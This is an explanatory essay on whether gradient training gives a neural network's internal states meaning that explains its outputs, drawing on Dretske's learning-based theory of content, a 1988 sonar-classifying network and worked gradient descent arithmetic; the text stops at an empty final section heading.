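# Does Gradient Training Give a Neural Network's States Content That Explains Its Outputs?

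## The question and the steps for judging a case

A neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number that the learning process adjusts. People who build and study these networks often say that one internal state "represents" a face, or that another "encodes" whether a noun is plural. This implies that the state is about something, and that what it is about helps explain what the network does next.

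Long before anyone made the claim about machines, philosophers argued over whether learning gives brain states content that explains behavior. The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state gets its meaning from the learning that gave it its place in the system. The opposing view is that a trained network is a set of numbers with certain statistical properties, and that we can explain its outputs without knowing its history.

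### The sonar network

In 1988 R. Paul Gorman, of the company Allied-Signal, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski published a study of a network that distinguished sonar echoes off a metal cylinder from echoes off a rock of roughly the same shape. The public copy of their data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connectionist Bench (Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks)*, contains 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock, taken at many angles. Each echo is a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, and each number gives the energy in one frequency band over a certain period of time. Each list is labeled "M" (for "mine") if the echo came from the cylinder and "R" if it came from the rock.

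The network had 60 input units, one for each number, and two output units, one for the cylinder and one for the rock. Most versions also had a layer of hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs, between them. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. If each unit connects to every unit in the following layer, a version with 12 hidden units has 60 × 12 connections into the hidden layer and 12 × 2 out of it, for a total of 744 weights.

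When the network processes an echo, each input unit takes the value of its number. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a limited range, commonly between 0 and 1. The result is the unit's activation. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which a common squeezing function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns into about 0.75. As Hinton (1992) explained in *Scientific American*, the input activities and the connection weights determine what each hidden unit does. The output units repeat the procedure on the hidden activations, and the more active output unit gives the verdict. An activation lasts for one echo, but the weights usually stay the same from one echo to the next once training is over.

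The weights start out random, so the network's verdicts are worthless at first. Training improves them by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the correct outputs for a cylinder echo are 1 and 0, and the network produces 0.6 and 0.3, one common loss squares the two errors and adds them, which gives 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The procedure for reducing the loss is called gradient descent. It calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss most. The size of each shift depends on the activity at the sending end of the connection and the error at the receiving end, so correlations in the data affect the weights.

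*Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the documentation that Scott Fahlman maintained for the data set, lists Gorman and Sejnowski's settings. The starting weights were random values between −0.3 and +0.3, and each network went through its training set 300 times. Errors smaller than 0.2 counted as zero, so an echo that the network already handled well stopped changing the weights. In one series of experiments, the two researchers used 104 echoes for training and a separate 104 for testing, and tried to spread the angles evenly between the two sets. Networks with 12 hidden units classified 90.4% of the test echoes correctly on average, compared with 73.1% for networks with no hidden units. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have had information from the raw signal that the 60 numbers leave out.

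Hidden units are worth asking about because they make the difference between 73.1% and 90.4%. Without them, a network can only add up the separate contributions of its inputs, so it cannot do some tasks. *Learning Internal Representations* gives the standard example, exclusive-or, in which the output must be 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The pairs 0-0 and 1-1 then need the same output even though they differ in both inputs. The chapter calls what hidden units contribute "internal representations", meaning recodings of the input that make the task solvable. It remains open whether these recodings are about anything.

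Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that today's language models have the same ingredients in far larger quantities. In pretraining, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

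Suppose that one hidden unit in the trained sonar network has a high activation for nearly every cylinder echo and a low one for nearly every rock echo, so that high activation might be taken to mean "metal". Anyone with the 744 weights and the 60 numbers could compute the verdict by hand without mentioning metal, so the meaning seems to play no part in explaining the verdict. Dretske's comparison for this worry, which appears in *It Is What You Think*, is a brick that breaks a window. The fact that someone made the brick in Hoboken is irrelevant to why the window broke.

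The same difficulty arises for brains. Two years after the sonar study, Sejnowski took it up with the philosopher Patricia Churchland in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990). They described an argument that no theory of nerve cells can do justice to belief, because we identify a belief by what it is about, such as Mars being warmer than Venus, while nerve cells respond only to causal properties. They rejected the conclusion. Being about something, they argued, is "not a spooky relation but a neurobiological relation", and a theory of it would have to consider how nervous systems evolved and developed as well as what their states now do. They admitted that this reply was cryptic, but it brings in both the origin of a state and its present role, which do not always match.

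### Content and error

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what has to be so for the state to be true or accurate. A state with content must be able to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this by contrasting smoke with a sentence. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire only in the sense that there is no smoke there without fire, and meaning of that kind can't be false. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is perfectly well, and thoughts are like the sentence in this respect. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig writes in a critical study of Dretske that "whatever represents can misrepresent" (Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*).

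It is hard to say what counts as an error in the sonar network. At 90.4% correct, the average 12-unit network got about ten of its 104 test echoes wrong. Suppose one of these came from a rock at an awkward angle that strongly activated the supposed "metal" unit. We could say that the unit means "metal" and was mistaken, or that it means "metal, or a rock at that angle" and made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and their stock example is a fox that someone takes for a dog in poor light. The activation is the same under both descriptions, so inspecting it more closely will not help us choose between them.

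The label "R" on the echo doesn't help either, because it shows only that the network failed by its builders' standard. The label gets its meaning from people, just as a red octagon at a crossroads means "stop" through an arrangement among drivers. The dispute is about whether the hidden state has content of its own, apart from what its users take it to mean. The users' descriptions also vary. The metal object was a cylinder, its letter in the data stands for "mine", and Skokowski (1996), in *Mental Content and the Causal History of Neural Substrates*, calls it a submarine in one paragraph and a mine in the next.

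### Triggering and structuring causes

When someone presses the right-arrow key on a keyboard, the cursor moves one place. The key press explains why the cursor moved on that occasion, while the wiring and software explain why pressing that key moves the cursor instead of dimming the screen or doing nothing. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, made this distinction with a computer mouse. The triggering cause is the event that sets off an effect on a particular occasion. The structuring cause is what made the system respond to that kind of trigger with that kind of effect.

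Examples of structuring causes differ on whether the cause is a present condition or a past event. Dretske counted hardware and programming, which are present conditions, as structuring causes of the cursor's movement. Ludwig explains the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. There the structuring cause is a past event, in which someone connected the thermostat to the heater and not to the washing machine. In a trained network, the structuring cause could likewise be the present weights or the training that produced them. If it were the present weights, no one would need to mention the past. The definition above points to the training, since it defines a structuring cause as what *made* the system the way it is.

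The pencil-and-paper calculation proves less than it seemed to, because it explains only why the network produced "cylinder" for this echo just now. A complete explanation of that can leave unexplained why the network is built so that echoes of this sort lead to "cylinder". Meaning might play no part in the calculation and still help explain how the network came to have weights that give this result.

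### Two rival accounts

On a learning-history account, content depends on the past process that shaped a state. In Dretske's version, a state acquires content when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicated, meaning the conditions it dependably went with. Skokowski applies a simpler, related idea to the sonar network. He assumes that B carries information about A if A causes B and B occurs only if A occurs. A training history, H, causes a set of weights, W. For the "only if" condition, he argues that a network is extremely unlikely to have weights that can do the task without such a history. He treats H and W as types, since a different order of echoes would produce slightly different weights and much the same performance. He concludes that the weights carry information about the kind of events that shaped them. However, the "only if" condition requires that such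 weights be impossible without that history, not just very unlikely. His conclusion also falls well short of showing that a hidden activation means "metal". Finally, information in his strict sense cannot be false, so it does not yet allow for error.

A statistical description of the same network uses only its present weights and activations and the correlations among them. An investigator could run all 208 echoes through the finished network, record the hidden activations, and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen feature such as "cylinder" from those activations. There are good reasons to stop there. Anyone with the network can repeat the measurements, even if the training records are lost, and the past can affect an output only through the weights it left behind. Ludwig offers the supporting intuition that if we were told a person had existed for exactly five minutes,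 we would still explain what he did by his reasons. But the same activation may correlate with metal, with a certain pattern of frequencies and with the letter "M", and the correlations alone give no ground for counting any activation as an error. Millière and Buckner add that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the network relies on it. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and watch the outputs. A good score on the task does not settle the question either, since a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new echo the label of the most similar stored one, got 82.7% of the sonar data right with no hidden units.

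### The judgements, in order

Deciding whether a network state has content that explains the network's outputs involves answering nine questions. They are best answered in order, because most of them depend on answers to earlier ones. For instance, we need to know which state is meant before we can usefully ask which training examples shaped it.

1. What standard applies? If a dependable correlation is enough, there is content nearly everywhere, in tree rings as much as in networks. Dretske's standard is stricter, since it requires that the state can be wrong and that what it indicated had a part in shaping behaviour.
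2. How did training move the weights? A claim that learning conferred content has to fit what gradient descent actually does to each connection.
3. Which part of the network is in question? "The network has learned what metal sounds like" could be about a lasting set of weights or about an activation that comes and goes with each echo.
4. What do the present statistics show? The investigator needs to know how closely the state goes with metal, and whether changing the state changes the verdict.
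5. Which training facts shaped the state? "It trained on cylinder echoes" is too coarse. When Gorman and Sejnowski divided their echoes at random, some divisions gave poor results, and the likely reason in *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks* is that the test echoes came from angles that were scarce in training.
6. Does the state have a function? A function is something the state is supposed to do and can fail to do, as a heart can fail to pump. A regular effect is not enough, since a heart also regularly makes a noise.
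7. What is the state about? The candidates for the sonar unit include metal, cylinders, mines and a pattern in 60 numbers. For a language model the corresponding choice is often between words and the things that the words describe.
8. Does that content explain the output? One can assign the right content to a state and still find that it is as irrelevant to the output as Hoboken is to the broken window.
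9. Would a different past matter? Imagine a second sonar network whose weights match the trained one exactly, but by chance. The two would give the same verdict on every echo. If only the trained network has content, then content makes no difference to any verdict. If both have it, training was not necessary for it.

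## Dretske's account of how learning makes meaning a cause

The first judgment is about what has to be true of a state before its content helps explain an output. Dretske developed his answer in two books. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) is about how one thing can carry information about another, and *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is about how the meaning of an internal state can help explain what an animal does. He used the idea of information from the first book in the second, but had to add to it because information as he defined it can't be false.

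### Information and the problem of error

A car's fuel gauge carries information about the tank because its reading depends on how much fuel there is. Under the definition in Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is exactly 1 given r and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. The gauge therefore carries the information that there is fuel left only if, given its reading, it is certain that there is some.

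Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability of 1, though it sounds too strict. With any lower threshold, information could be lost along a chain even if every link met the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and a signal makes one event 0.91 probable, which in turn makes an earlier event 0.91 probable. Each link meets the threshold, but the signal may make the earlier event only 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83 probable. Dretske also wanted to keep the tie between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, before looking, that it is red, so it would be odd to say he has the information that it is.

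No gauge is accurate in every circumstance, because its spring might weaken or someone might tamper with it. Dretske therefore assumed that certain background conditions, which he called channel conditions, stay fixed, and he calculated probabilities given them. The relation between a signal and its source also has to be lawful. If two rooms both happen to be at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because its reading would stay the same if the other room cooled down.

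Dretske's 1981 book uses learning to explain how beliefs can be false. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has set off a structure that developed to carry information about birds. The structure keeps its content, so the child is wrong. Dretske compared this with a patch of blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers gave it that role, even where a careless mapmaker has printed it over dry land.

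The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to this step in a 1984 paper. If an airplane had passed overhead during the lessons, the child would have called that a bird too. So the structure never carried the information that something was a bird, only that it was a bird or an airplane, and the child was not mistaken in calling a later airplane a bird. Distinguishing the lessons from what came after does not help, because the structure would have responded to the same things in both periods. This is the disjunction problem again, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Fodor's paper with the best-known version of it.

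Dretske responded by relying more heavily on functions. A state whose function is to indicate something can fail to do so, and so can be wrong. He developed this idea in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", which Feser (2010) discusses. When a faulty doorbell rings with nobody at the door, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because we gave the doorbell the function of indicating that. For a natural function, Dretske turned to marine bacteria that steer by the earth's magnetic field. They thrive only without oxygen, and in the northern hemisphere the field guides them away from the oxygen-rich water at the surface.

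If the function of the mechanism is to keep the bacteria away from oxygen, a bacterium that someone lures to the surface with a magnet has misrepresented where the oxygen is. But one could equally hold that the function is only to follow the magnetic field, in which case the bacterium made no mistake. Also, even if a state has a function, it doesn't follow that its meaning influences what the individual does. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske tried to solve both problems by looking at how an individual animal comes to use its internal states.

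### Behavior as a process

A rat does something when it lifts its paw, but not when an experimenter lifts the paw for it, even if the paw moves in just the same way. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain that for Dretske the difference is that behavior needs a cause inside the animal. He called this internal state C and the movement M, and he identified the behavior with the process of C's causing M. M is only the product of that process.

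The rest of the argument depends on this distinction. To explain M, we only need to find C and describe its electrical and chemical effects. To explain the behavior, we have to explain why C causes M rather than some other movement, which requires a structuring cause.

A structuring cause need not involve meaning. Lockery and Stich describe a thermostat whose metal strip bends as the house warms up, and which is connected to the motor of a garage door. The owner may have connected them to let the dog out in warm weather, or someone may have done it as a joke. But if an electrician had crossed two wires, the fact that the strip indicates temperature would not help explain why the thermostat was connected to the motor.

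Dretske's earlier book gave an account of how information can be a cause. Suppose your friend's agreed signal is three quick knocks, a pause and three more. Dretske proposed that the information that your friend has arrived causes your belief if the pattern of the knocks produces the belief, since the pattern carries the information. The loudness of the knocks might frighten away a fly, but any loud knocking would have done that. The proposal identifies which physical property of the knocks matters, but it doesn't explain how that pattern came to produce that belief in you. The 1988 account is meant to answer that kind of question.

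### How learning recruits a state

The simplest case is a hungry rat in a box with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever brings food, but only while the light is on. From the start, some state C of the rat's visual system indicates that the light is on (condition F), but C does not yet make the rat press anything. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. As this happens repeatedly, C gradually comes to cause the pressing movement, M. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, which is learning from the consequences of one's own actions.

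Many other states in the rat's brain could have come to control the pressing. C did so because food depended on the light and C indicated the light, a process Dretske calls recruitment. A state that correlated with the hum of a fan would not have gained control in the same way. So the fact that C indicates F helps explain why C causes M, and since the behavior just is C's causing M, that fact also helps explain the behavior.

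As Rupert explains in *Representation and Mental Representation*, Dretske accepted that C's physical properties alone move the paw on any given occasion. C's meaning therefore never becomes a triggering cause, but what C indicated helps explain why those properties lead to pressing and not to something else.

Dretske held that recruitment also gives C the function of indicating F. From then on C represents F, and can misrepresent it, for instance if a camera flash sets C off while the light is out. C therefore acquires its content when the fact that it indicates F begins to explain what C does. Dretske counted the resulting state as a belief, or at least a primitive one. He took from the philosopher Frank Ramsey the idea that beliefs are maps we steer by, so a state that indicates something but has no control over movement is not a belief.

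Lockery and Stich looked for something like recruitment in real nervous systems. Their best evidence came from the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Touches to different parts of the siphon excite different sensory cells, which connect to the motor cells that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired activity in one sensory cell with a shock to the tail, the gill responded more strongly to that cell, but not to a cell whose activity they had not paired with the shock. This is classical conditioning, in which the shock comes whatever the animal does, so it is not quite the rat's kind of learning. But it is selective in the way Dretske's account requires, because the connection that grew stronger was from the cell whose activity went with the shock. Since the connections existed before training, Lockery and Stich concluded that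 recruitment can consist in strengthening an existing connection. This matters for artificial networks, where training usually adjusts connections that exist from the start.

### The bird and the butterfly

In Dretske's example, a bird sees a monarch butterfly for the first time. Monarchs store a noxious substance from the milkweed they eat. The sight produces a state, C, in the bird's visual system that correlates with the presence of butterflies with the monarch's markings. C does not yet make the bird avoid monarchs, so the bird eats the butterfly and gets sick.

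The next time a monarch appears, C occurs again and the bird turns away (M). C already indicated the presence of a poisonous butterfly (F), but now it also causes M, because it indicated what made the bird sick. On Dretske's account, C now has the function of indicating F.

Later the bird meets a viceroy, a harmless species that has evolved to look like the monarch. C occurs, and the bird turns away. Because F is absent, C has failed to do what it is supposed to do, and it misrepresents the viceroy as one of the poisonous kind. This mistake explains why the bird avoids the viceroy, even though no viceroy had any part in making C a cause of M.

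It is less clear that F is exactly "poisonous butterfly". Lockery and Stich consider three candidates: poisonous monarchs, all monarchs (a few of which have no poison), and monarchs together with viceroys. Dretske's rule is that C represents whichever of the things it indicates explains why C causes M. They think this rule favors poisonous monarchs, and that this is the wrong result. Suppose a rat gets food for only some of the presses it makes while a light is on. By the same reasoning, its internal state would represent only the flashes that brought food, although the rat has surely learned about the light. If C instead represents everything that sets it off, it represents both monarchs and viceroys, and the bird never makes a mistake.

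The comparison with the rat is weaker than it looks if we keep to the strict definition of indication. The rat's state occurs at every flash, so it never indicated that a flash would bring food, and learning can't have recruited it for indicating that. But by the same definition, C did not indicate monarchs if there were viceroys around while the bird was learning. Dretske made this point in 1983 with an example of twins. If the man coming through the door could be Johnny, then seeing him does not carry the information that he is Jimmy, even if he is. A bird that learned in a place without viceroys may have had a state that indicated monarchs, but that state indicated poison only if all the monarchs there were poisonous.

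Rupert reads Dretske as more lenient about mixed surroundings. On his reading, a state that occurs with either cows or horses acquires the function of indicating cows if only cows ever led to success. On either reading, we can't identify F by examining the bird as it is now. We need to know what was around while it was learning, and which of those things made the difference to what it learned.

### Why natural selection and design are not enough

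An indicator can gain control of a movement without learning. A moth, for example, may hatch with hearing cells that respond to the cries of hunting bats and make it dive. It has these cells because, in its ancestors, such cells indicated bats, and the moths that dived survived. This looks like recruitment spread over many generations. Dretske agreed that biological needs can give a state a function, but he denied that those needs make the state's meaning a cause of what the individual does.

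His reason is that the moth's cells make it dive because of the genes it inherited. The cells would do so even if every bat had died out before the moth hatched, though they would then not indicate bats. Selection explains why most moths alive today have such cells, which is a fact about the population. The fact that *this* moth's cells indicate bats did not influence how they came to cause diving. In a passage Rupert quotes, Dretske wrote that what internal states indicate can plausibly explain behavior only once there is learning that depends on using those states.

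The bird's case is different because the fact that C indicated something during the bird's own life changed what C causes. Another bird with the same ancestors may still eat viceroys because it never ate a monarch, and ancestry can't explain this difference. Lockery and Stich, who reject much of Dretske's account as a model of human belief, agree with him here. They write that a complete description of the nerve cells would not explain why one rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin does not. Critics dispute whether the fact that C once indicated something explains anything that the present connections don't.

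Design is closer to learning in one respect. An engineer connects the strip in a thermostat to the furnace because the strip indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps explain the connection. But it does so only through the engineer, who knew what the strip indicated and wanted a warm house. This explains the thermostat's behavior by appealing to the engineer's beliefs and desires, which are the kind of thing Dretske set out to explain.

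### What a built device would need

Dretske (2009), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, first published in 1994, turned this into a requirement on any attempt to build a mind. He claimed that knowing how a thing is made is necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. He admitted that the title is not quite true, since a person may understand how something works but be unable to afford the parts. Nor does putting a thing together guarantee understanding it. His son once assembled a television set from a kit and learned nothing about how television works.

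A recipe also has to start from ingredients that don't already have the feature it is meant to explain. A recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient doesn't explain what candy is. Likewise, a recipe for thought can't include thoughts, and for Dretske this rules out other people's interpretations as well. If engineers build a device and declare that one of its states means "metal", they have supplied the meaning from their own minds.

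The ingredients in Dretske's recipe may have a simpler kind of aboutness. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes on the paper from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske thought this kind was easy to find, since even a hardware-store compass has it. A compass needle indicates magnetic north whether or not anyone reads it. But if a nearby magnet deflects the needle, it is wrong only because we use compasses to find north. The recipe still has to supply a standard of error that does not come from the users.

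On the 1988 account, a built device could get that standard from its own learning. The builder can provide states that indicate things, a way of producing outputs, and a way for the results of those outputs to change the connections between states and outputs. But the device's own learning has to establish those connections. If the builder puts them in by hand because he knows what each state indicates, the device is in the same position as the thermostat.

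Dretske also allowed that whether a device has thoughts might depend on its origin as well as its makeup. A $100 bill made in a basement is a forgery even if it passes as genuine. If thoughts are like that, an exact copy of a device that had learned might lack the original's thoughts.

### The conditions a case must meet

On Dretske's account, a state has content that explains an output if it meets the conditions below. In a neural network, C would be an internal state, F a condition in the world or in the input, and M the output or a step toward it.

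1. C indicated F while the system was learning. Given C, F had to be certain in the circumstances of the time, and not by luck. Two telephones that always happen to ring together carry no information about each other.
2. C causes M from inside the system. If an experimenter moves the rat's paw, or a programmer types in the output, the movement or output is not the system's own behavior.
3. Learning in this same system gave C its control over M. Rupert adds that learning may also maintain a control that C had innately. A connection that the system inherited and that learning never affected does not count.
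4. C came to cause M because it indicated F. It is not enough that C indicated F and also came to cause M. If the rat had received food for every press, whether the light was on or off, C might still have become one of the causes of pressing, but the light would not have been the reason.
5. The explanation does not depend on what someone else thought C indicated. A person may arrange the training, as the experimenter did with the light and the lever, but must not choose the connection on the strength of knowing what C means. For networks, the difficult question is how far the developers' choice of a loss and of labeled examples already does this.
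6. C can occur without F, and when it does, it is in error. This requires an F that is narrower than "whatever sets C off". If nobody can justify a narrower one from the history of learning, C has no content by this standard.
7. The output in question came about through the connection that learning produced. C may have the right history and still play no part on a particular occasion, as when a gust of wind, and not C, drives the bird away from the butterfly.

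## How gradient descent turns correlations into weights

Dretske's fourth condition requires that a state came to control an output because of what the state indicated. Training changes only a network's weights, so what a state indicated can have this effect only through the rule that updates them. For a single unit, that rule changes each weight according to how its input correlates with the error remaining at that point in training, which can differ considerably from how the input correlates with something in the world.

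### The rule for one unit

Take a unit with two inputs and no squeezing function, so that its output is w1 × input 1 + w2 × input 2. The error is the target minus the output, and the loss is half the average of the squared errors. (The half only cancels a 2 that would otherwise appear in the result.)

Suppose that on one example the target is 1, the output is 0.6 and input 2 is 0.5. The error is 0.4, and half its square is 0.08. If we raise w2 by 0.01, the output rises by 0.005, the error shrinks to 0.395, and half its square falls to about 0.078. The drop of 0.002 equals the error (0.4) times the input (0.5) times the change in the weight (0.01). The same holds for any example and any tiny change, so gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average of error times input over the training examples:

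change in weight = learning rate × average of (error × input)

The developers choose the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. A weight rises if the product of its input and the error is positive on average, falls if that average is negative, and doesn't change if it is zero. The rule for the last layer of a language model in pretraining has the same form. The error for the word that came next is 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and the error for every other word is the negative of the probability the model gave that word.

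Since the error is the target minus the output, we can write the average for input 2 in more detail:

average of (error × input 2) = average of (target × input 2) − w1 × average of (input 1 × input 2) − w2 × average of (input 2 × input 2)

The product of the target and input 2 depends only on the data. The two subtracted terms also depend on the weights, and they measure how much of the relation between the target and input 2 the output already accounts for. If input 1 has a large weight and usually agrees with input 2, changing input 2's weight may not reduce the error any further.

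Psychologists arrived at nearly the same rule for animals. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) quotes Robert Rescorla's 1988 remark that the networks' rule is "virtually identical" to the Rescorla-Wagner model of Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal adjusts the strength of each stimulus by the total error. The model accounts for blocking, in which a rat that already expects a shock when it hears a noise learns little about a light that later comes on with the noise, even though the light predicts the shock just as well.

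### The rule for a hidden unit

A hidden unit has no target, so it has no error of its own. It affects the output through its outgoing weight. The hidden unit in the sonar example has inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and an activation of about 0.75. Suppose that its outgoing weight is 0.4, the output is 0.5 too low, and the learning rate is 0.1. The rule above, with the activation as the input, raises the outgoing weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.04.

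For an incoming weight, we have to follow a small increase through the unit. The squeezing function passes on only part of any change in the sum, about 0.19 of it at this point on the curve. The outgoing weight then passes on 0.4 of that. So the weight on the input of 0.8 rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.19 × 0.8 ≈ 0.003. In general:

change in incoming weight = learning rate × average of (output error × outgoing weight × slope of the squeezing function × input)

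If the unit feeds several outputs, we multiply each output's error by the weight connecting the unit to that output, then add the results. Backpropagation repeats this step from the last layer back to the first.

The change in the incoming weight depends on the outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight had been −0.4, the incoming weight would have fallen by 0.003 instead of rising, and if it had been 0, the incoming weight would not have changed. So what a hidden unit comes to respond to depends on how it already affects the output, which is random at the start of training. In Dretske's example, the rat's visual state indicated the light before any training, so learning only had to connect that state to the lever. In a network, training changes what a unit responds to at the same time as it changes what the response leads to. Whether this gives the unit a function is a further question.

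Only activations, weights and errors appear in these formulas. In the sonar network, metal could affect the weights only through the 60 numbers and the label. If someone had swapped every "M" and "R" by mistake, the same echoes would have pushed the weights into the output units the opposite way at the first step, although the echoes' relation to metal was unchanged. If an equipment quirk had appeared with every cylinder and no rock, the products of error and activation would have been the same whether we described a unit as responding to the metal or to the quirk.

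### Case A: a perfect input and one that is right 90% of the time

Suppose the target is +1 or −1, equally often. Input 1 always equals the target. Input 2 equals the target 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Both weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and each step uses the average gradient over all the examples.

At first the output is 0, so the error equals the target. Error times input averages 1 for input 1 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for input 2, and one step takes the weights to 0.5 and 0.4. The output is now 0.9 times the target when the inputs agree, leaving an error of size 0.1, and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 times the target when they disagree, leaving an error of size 0.9. The next step doesn't change w2, because the many small errors push it up exactly as much as the few large ones push it down (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). But that step increases w1, which shrinks the small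 errors further, so from then on the errors from disagreements outweigh them and w2 falls.

After t training steps, the sum of the weights, w1 + w2, is 1 − 0.1^t, and their difference, w1 − w2, is 1 − 0.9^t. So w1 = 1 − (0.1^t + 0.9^t)/2 and w2 = (0.9^t − 0.1^t)/2.

| Step | w1 | w2 | Average of error × input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.4 | −0.072 |
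| 5 | 0.705 | 0.295 | −0.059 |
| 10 | 0.826 | 0.174 | −0.035 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.003 | −0.0005 |

Input 2 predicts the target 90% of the time at both step 1 and step 50, but its share of the influence on the output falls from almost half to practically none. Someone who knew only that the input correlated with the target throughout training could not tell how much it influenced the output at either step.

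The point at which training stops therefore matters too. The verdicts don't indicate when that was, because the output has the correct sign on every example from the first step on. Gorman and Sejnowski's practice of counting errors below 0.2 as zero would also affect the weights. The examples on which the inputs agree would stop contributing after step 1, and the weights would stop changing after step 16, with w2 at about 0.04.

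Case A fits Dretske's account. Only input 1 indicated the target by his strict definition, since it alone made the target certain, and only input 1 still controls the output after training. But this result depends on input 1 being perfect. If it matched the target 95% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of input 2, the weights would settle at about 0.67 and 0.32. Input 2 would keep a third of the weight because it is sometimes right when input 1 is wrong. Gradient descent applies the same rule to perfect and imperfect correlations, so an account that requires indication with probability 1 would have to ignore some of the causes of the weights.

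### Case B: two perfect inputs of different size

Now suppose both inputs always match the target in sign, but input 2 takes the values +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1. Both weights start at zero again, and the learning rate is 0.1.

Both inputs carry the same information about the target. The correlation coefficient is 1 for both because it divides out the size of the quantities, but the rule doesn't. Input 2 is always twice input 1, so its product with the error is always twice as large, and w2 always moves twice as far as w1. The weights go to 0.1 and 0.2 after one step, to 0.15 and 0.3 after two, and end at 0.2 and 0.4. Input 1 then contributes 0.2 of the output and input 2 contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the inputs conflict in a new example, with input 1 at +1 and input 2 at −2, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which has the same sign as input 2.

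Many other pairs of weights also fit the training data perfectly, including 1 and 0, or 0 and 0.5. Training reached 0.2 and 0.4 because of the sizes of the inputs and because both weights started at zero. If w1 had started at 0.6, training would have ended with weights of 0.68 and 0.16, and input 1 would have outweighed input 2 when they conflicted.

Input 2 had to indicate the target to get any weight, but its share is larger than input 1's because its values are larger. If we rerun the training with an input 2 that still takes the values +2 and −2 but bears no relation to the target, it gets no weight. If we instead keep the relation and reduce the values to +1 and −1, both weights end at 0.5, and the inputs cancel out when they conflict. The size of input 2's values therefore explains why it has four times the influence of an equally good indicator. An output in which input 2 overrules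 input 1 depends both on what input 2 indicated and on the size of its values, and only the first of these concerns information.

The same problem arises for Dretske's animals. When a bright light and a faint sound both predict food, the more intense cue usually gains more control over the animal's behavior, which psychologists call overshadowing. Dretske can accept that intensity affects how much control a state gets, as long as he uses meaning to explain only why the state has control and not how much it has. That division is harder to make in a network, where several redundant states may contribute to an output and a change in their relative influence can reverse it.

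### Strong correlations come first

Adding a layer changes the order in which a network learns things. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the learning equations for networks with one hidden layer and no squeezing functions. Such a network can compute only what a single layer of weights could, but it learns differently because each layer's weights change at a rate that depends on the other's, as in the hidden-unit formula above. They assumed a learning rate so small that the weights change little over many examples, so correlations in the whole training set drive learning and no single example has much effect.

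In their small example, the inputs stand for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs for properties such as moving, flying and having bark. The correlations between items and properties break up into patterns. One distinguishes animals from plants, and weaker ones distinguish birds from fish and trees from flowers. In a network with a hidden layer, learning a pattern takes roughly ln(s/ε)/s units of time, where s is the pattern's strength and ε is a small number that sets both the starting strength and how close to s counts as learned. With ε at 0.01, a pattern of strength 2 takes 2.6 units and a pattern of strength 1 takes 4.6. In a single-layer network, the same patterns take nearly equal times, 5.3 and 4.6. So the network with a hidden layer learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, and each separation can come suddenly after a long period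 with little change.

In the interval, the network makes a mistake that nothing in its training data supports. Its predicted value of "can fly" for the salmon rises and then falls, because it has grouped the salmon with the canary and has not yet learned to tell them apart. Saxe and colleagues prove that a single layer never shows this rise and fall, assuming its inputs are nearly uncorrelated with each other. In case A the inputs are strongly correlated, and one of a single unit's weights rises and falls even though the unit's outputs on the training examples move steadily towards the target. In both cases, a correlation with no lasting effect influences the weights partway through training.

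### Easy features against reliable ones

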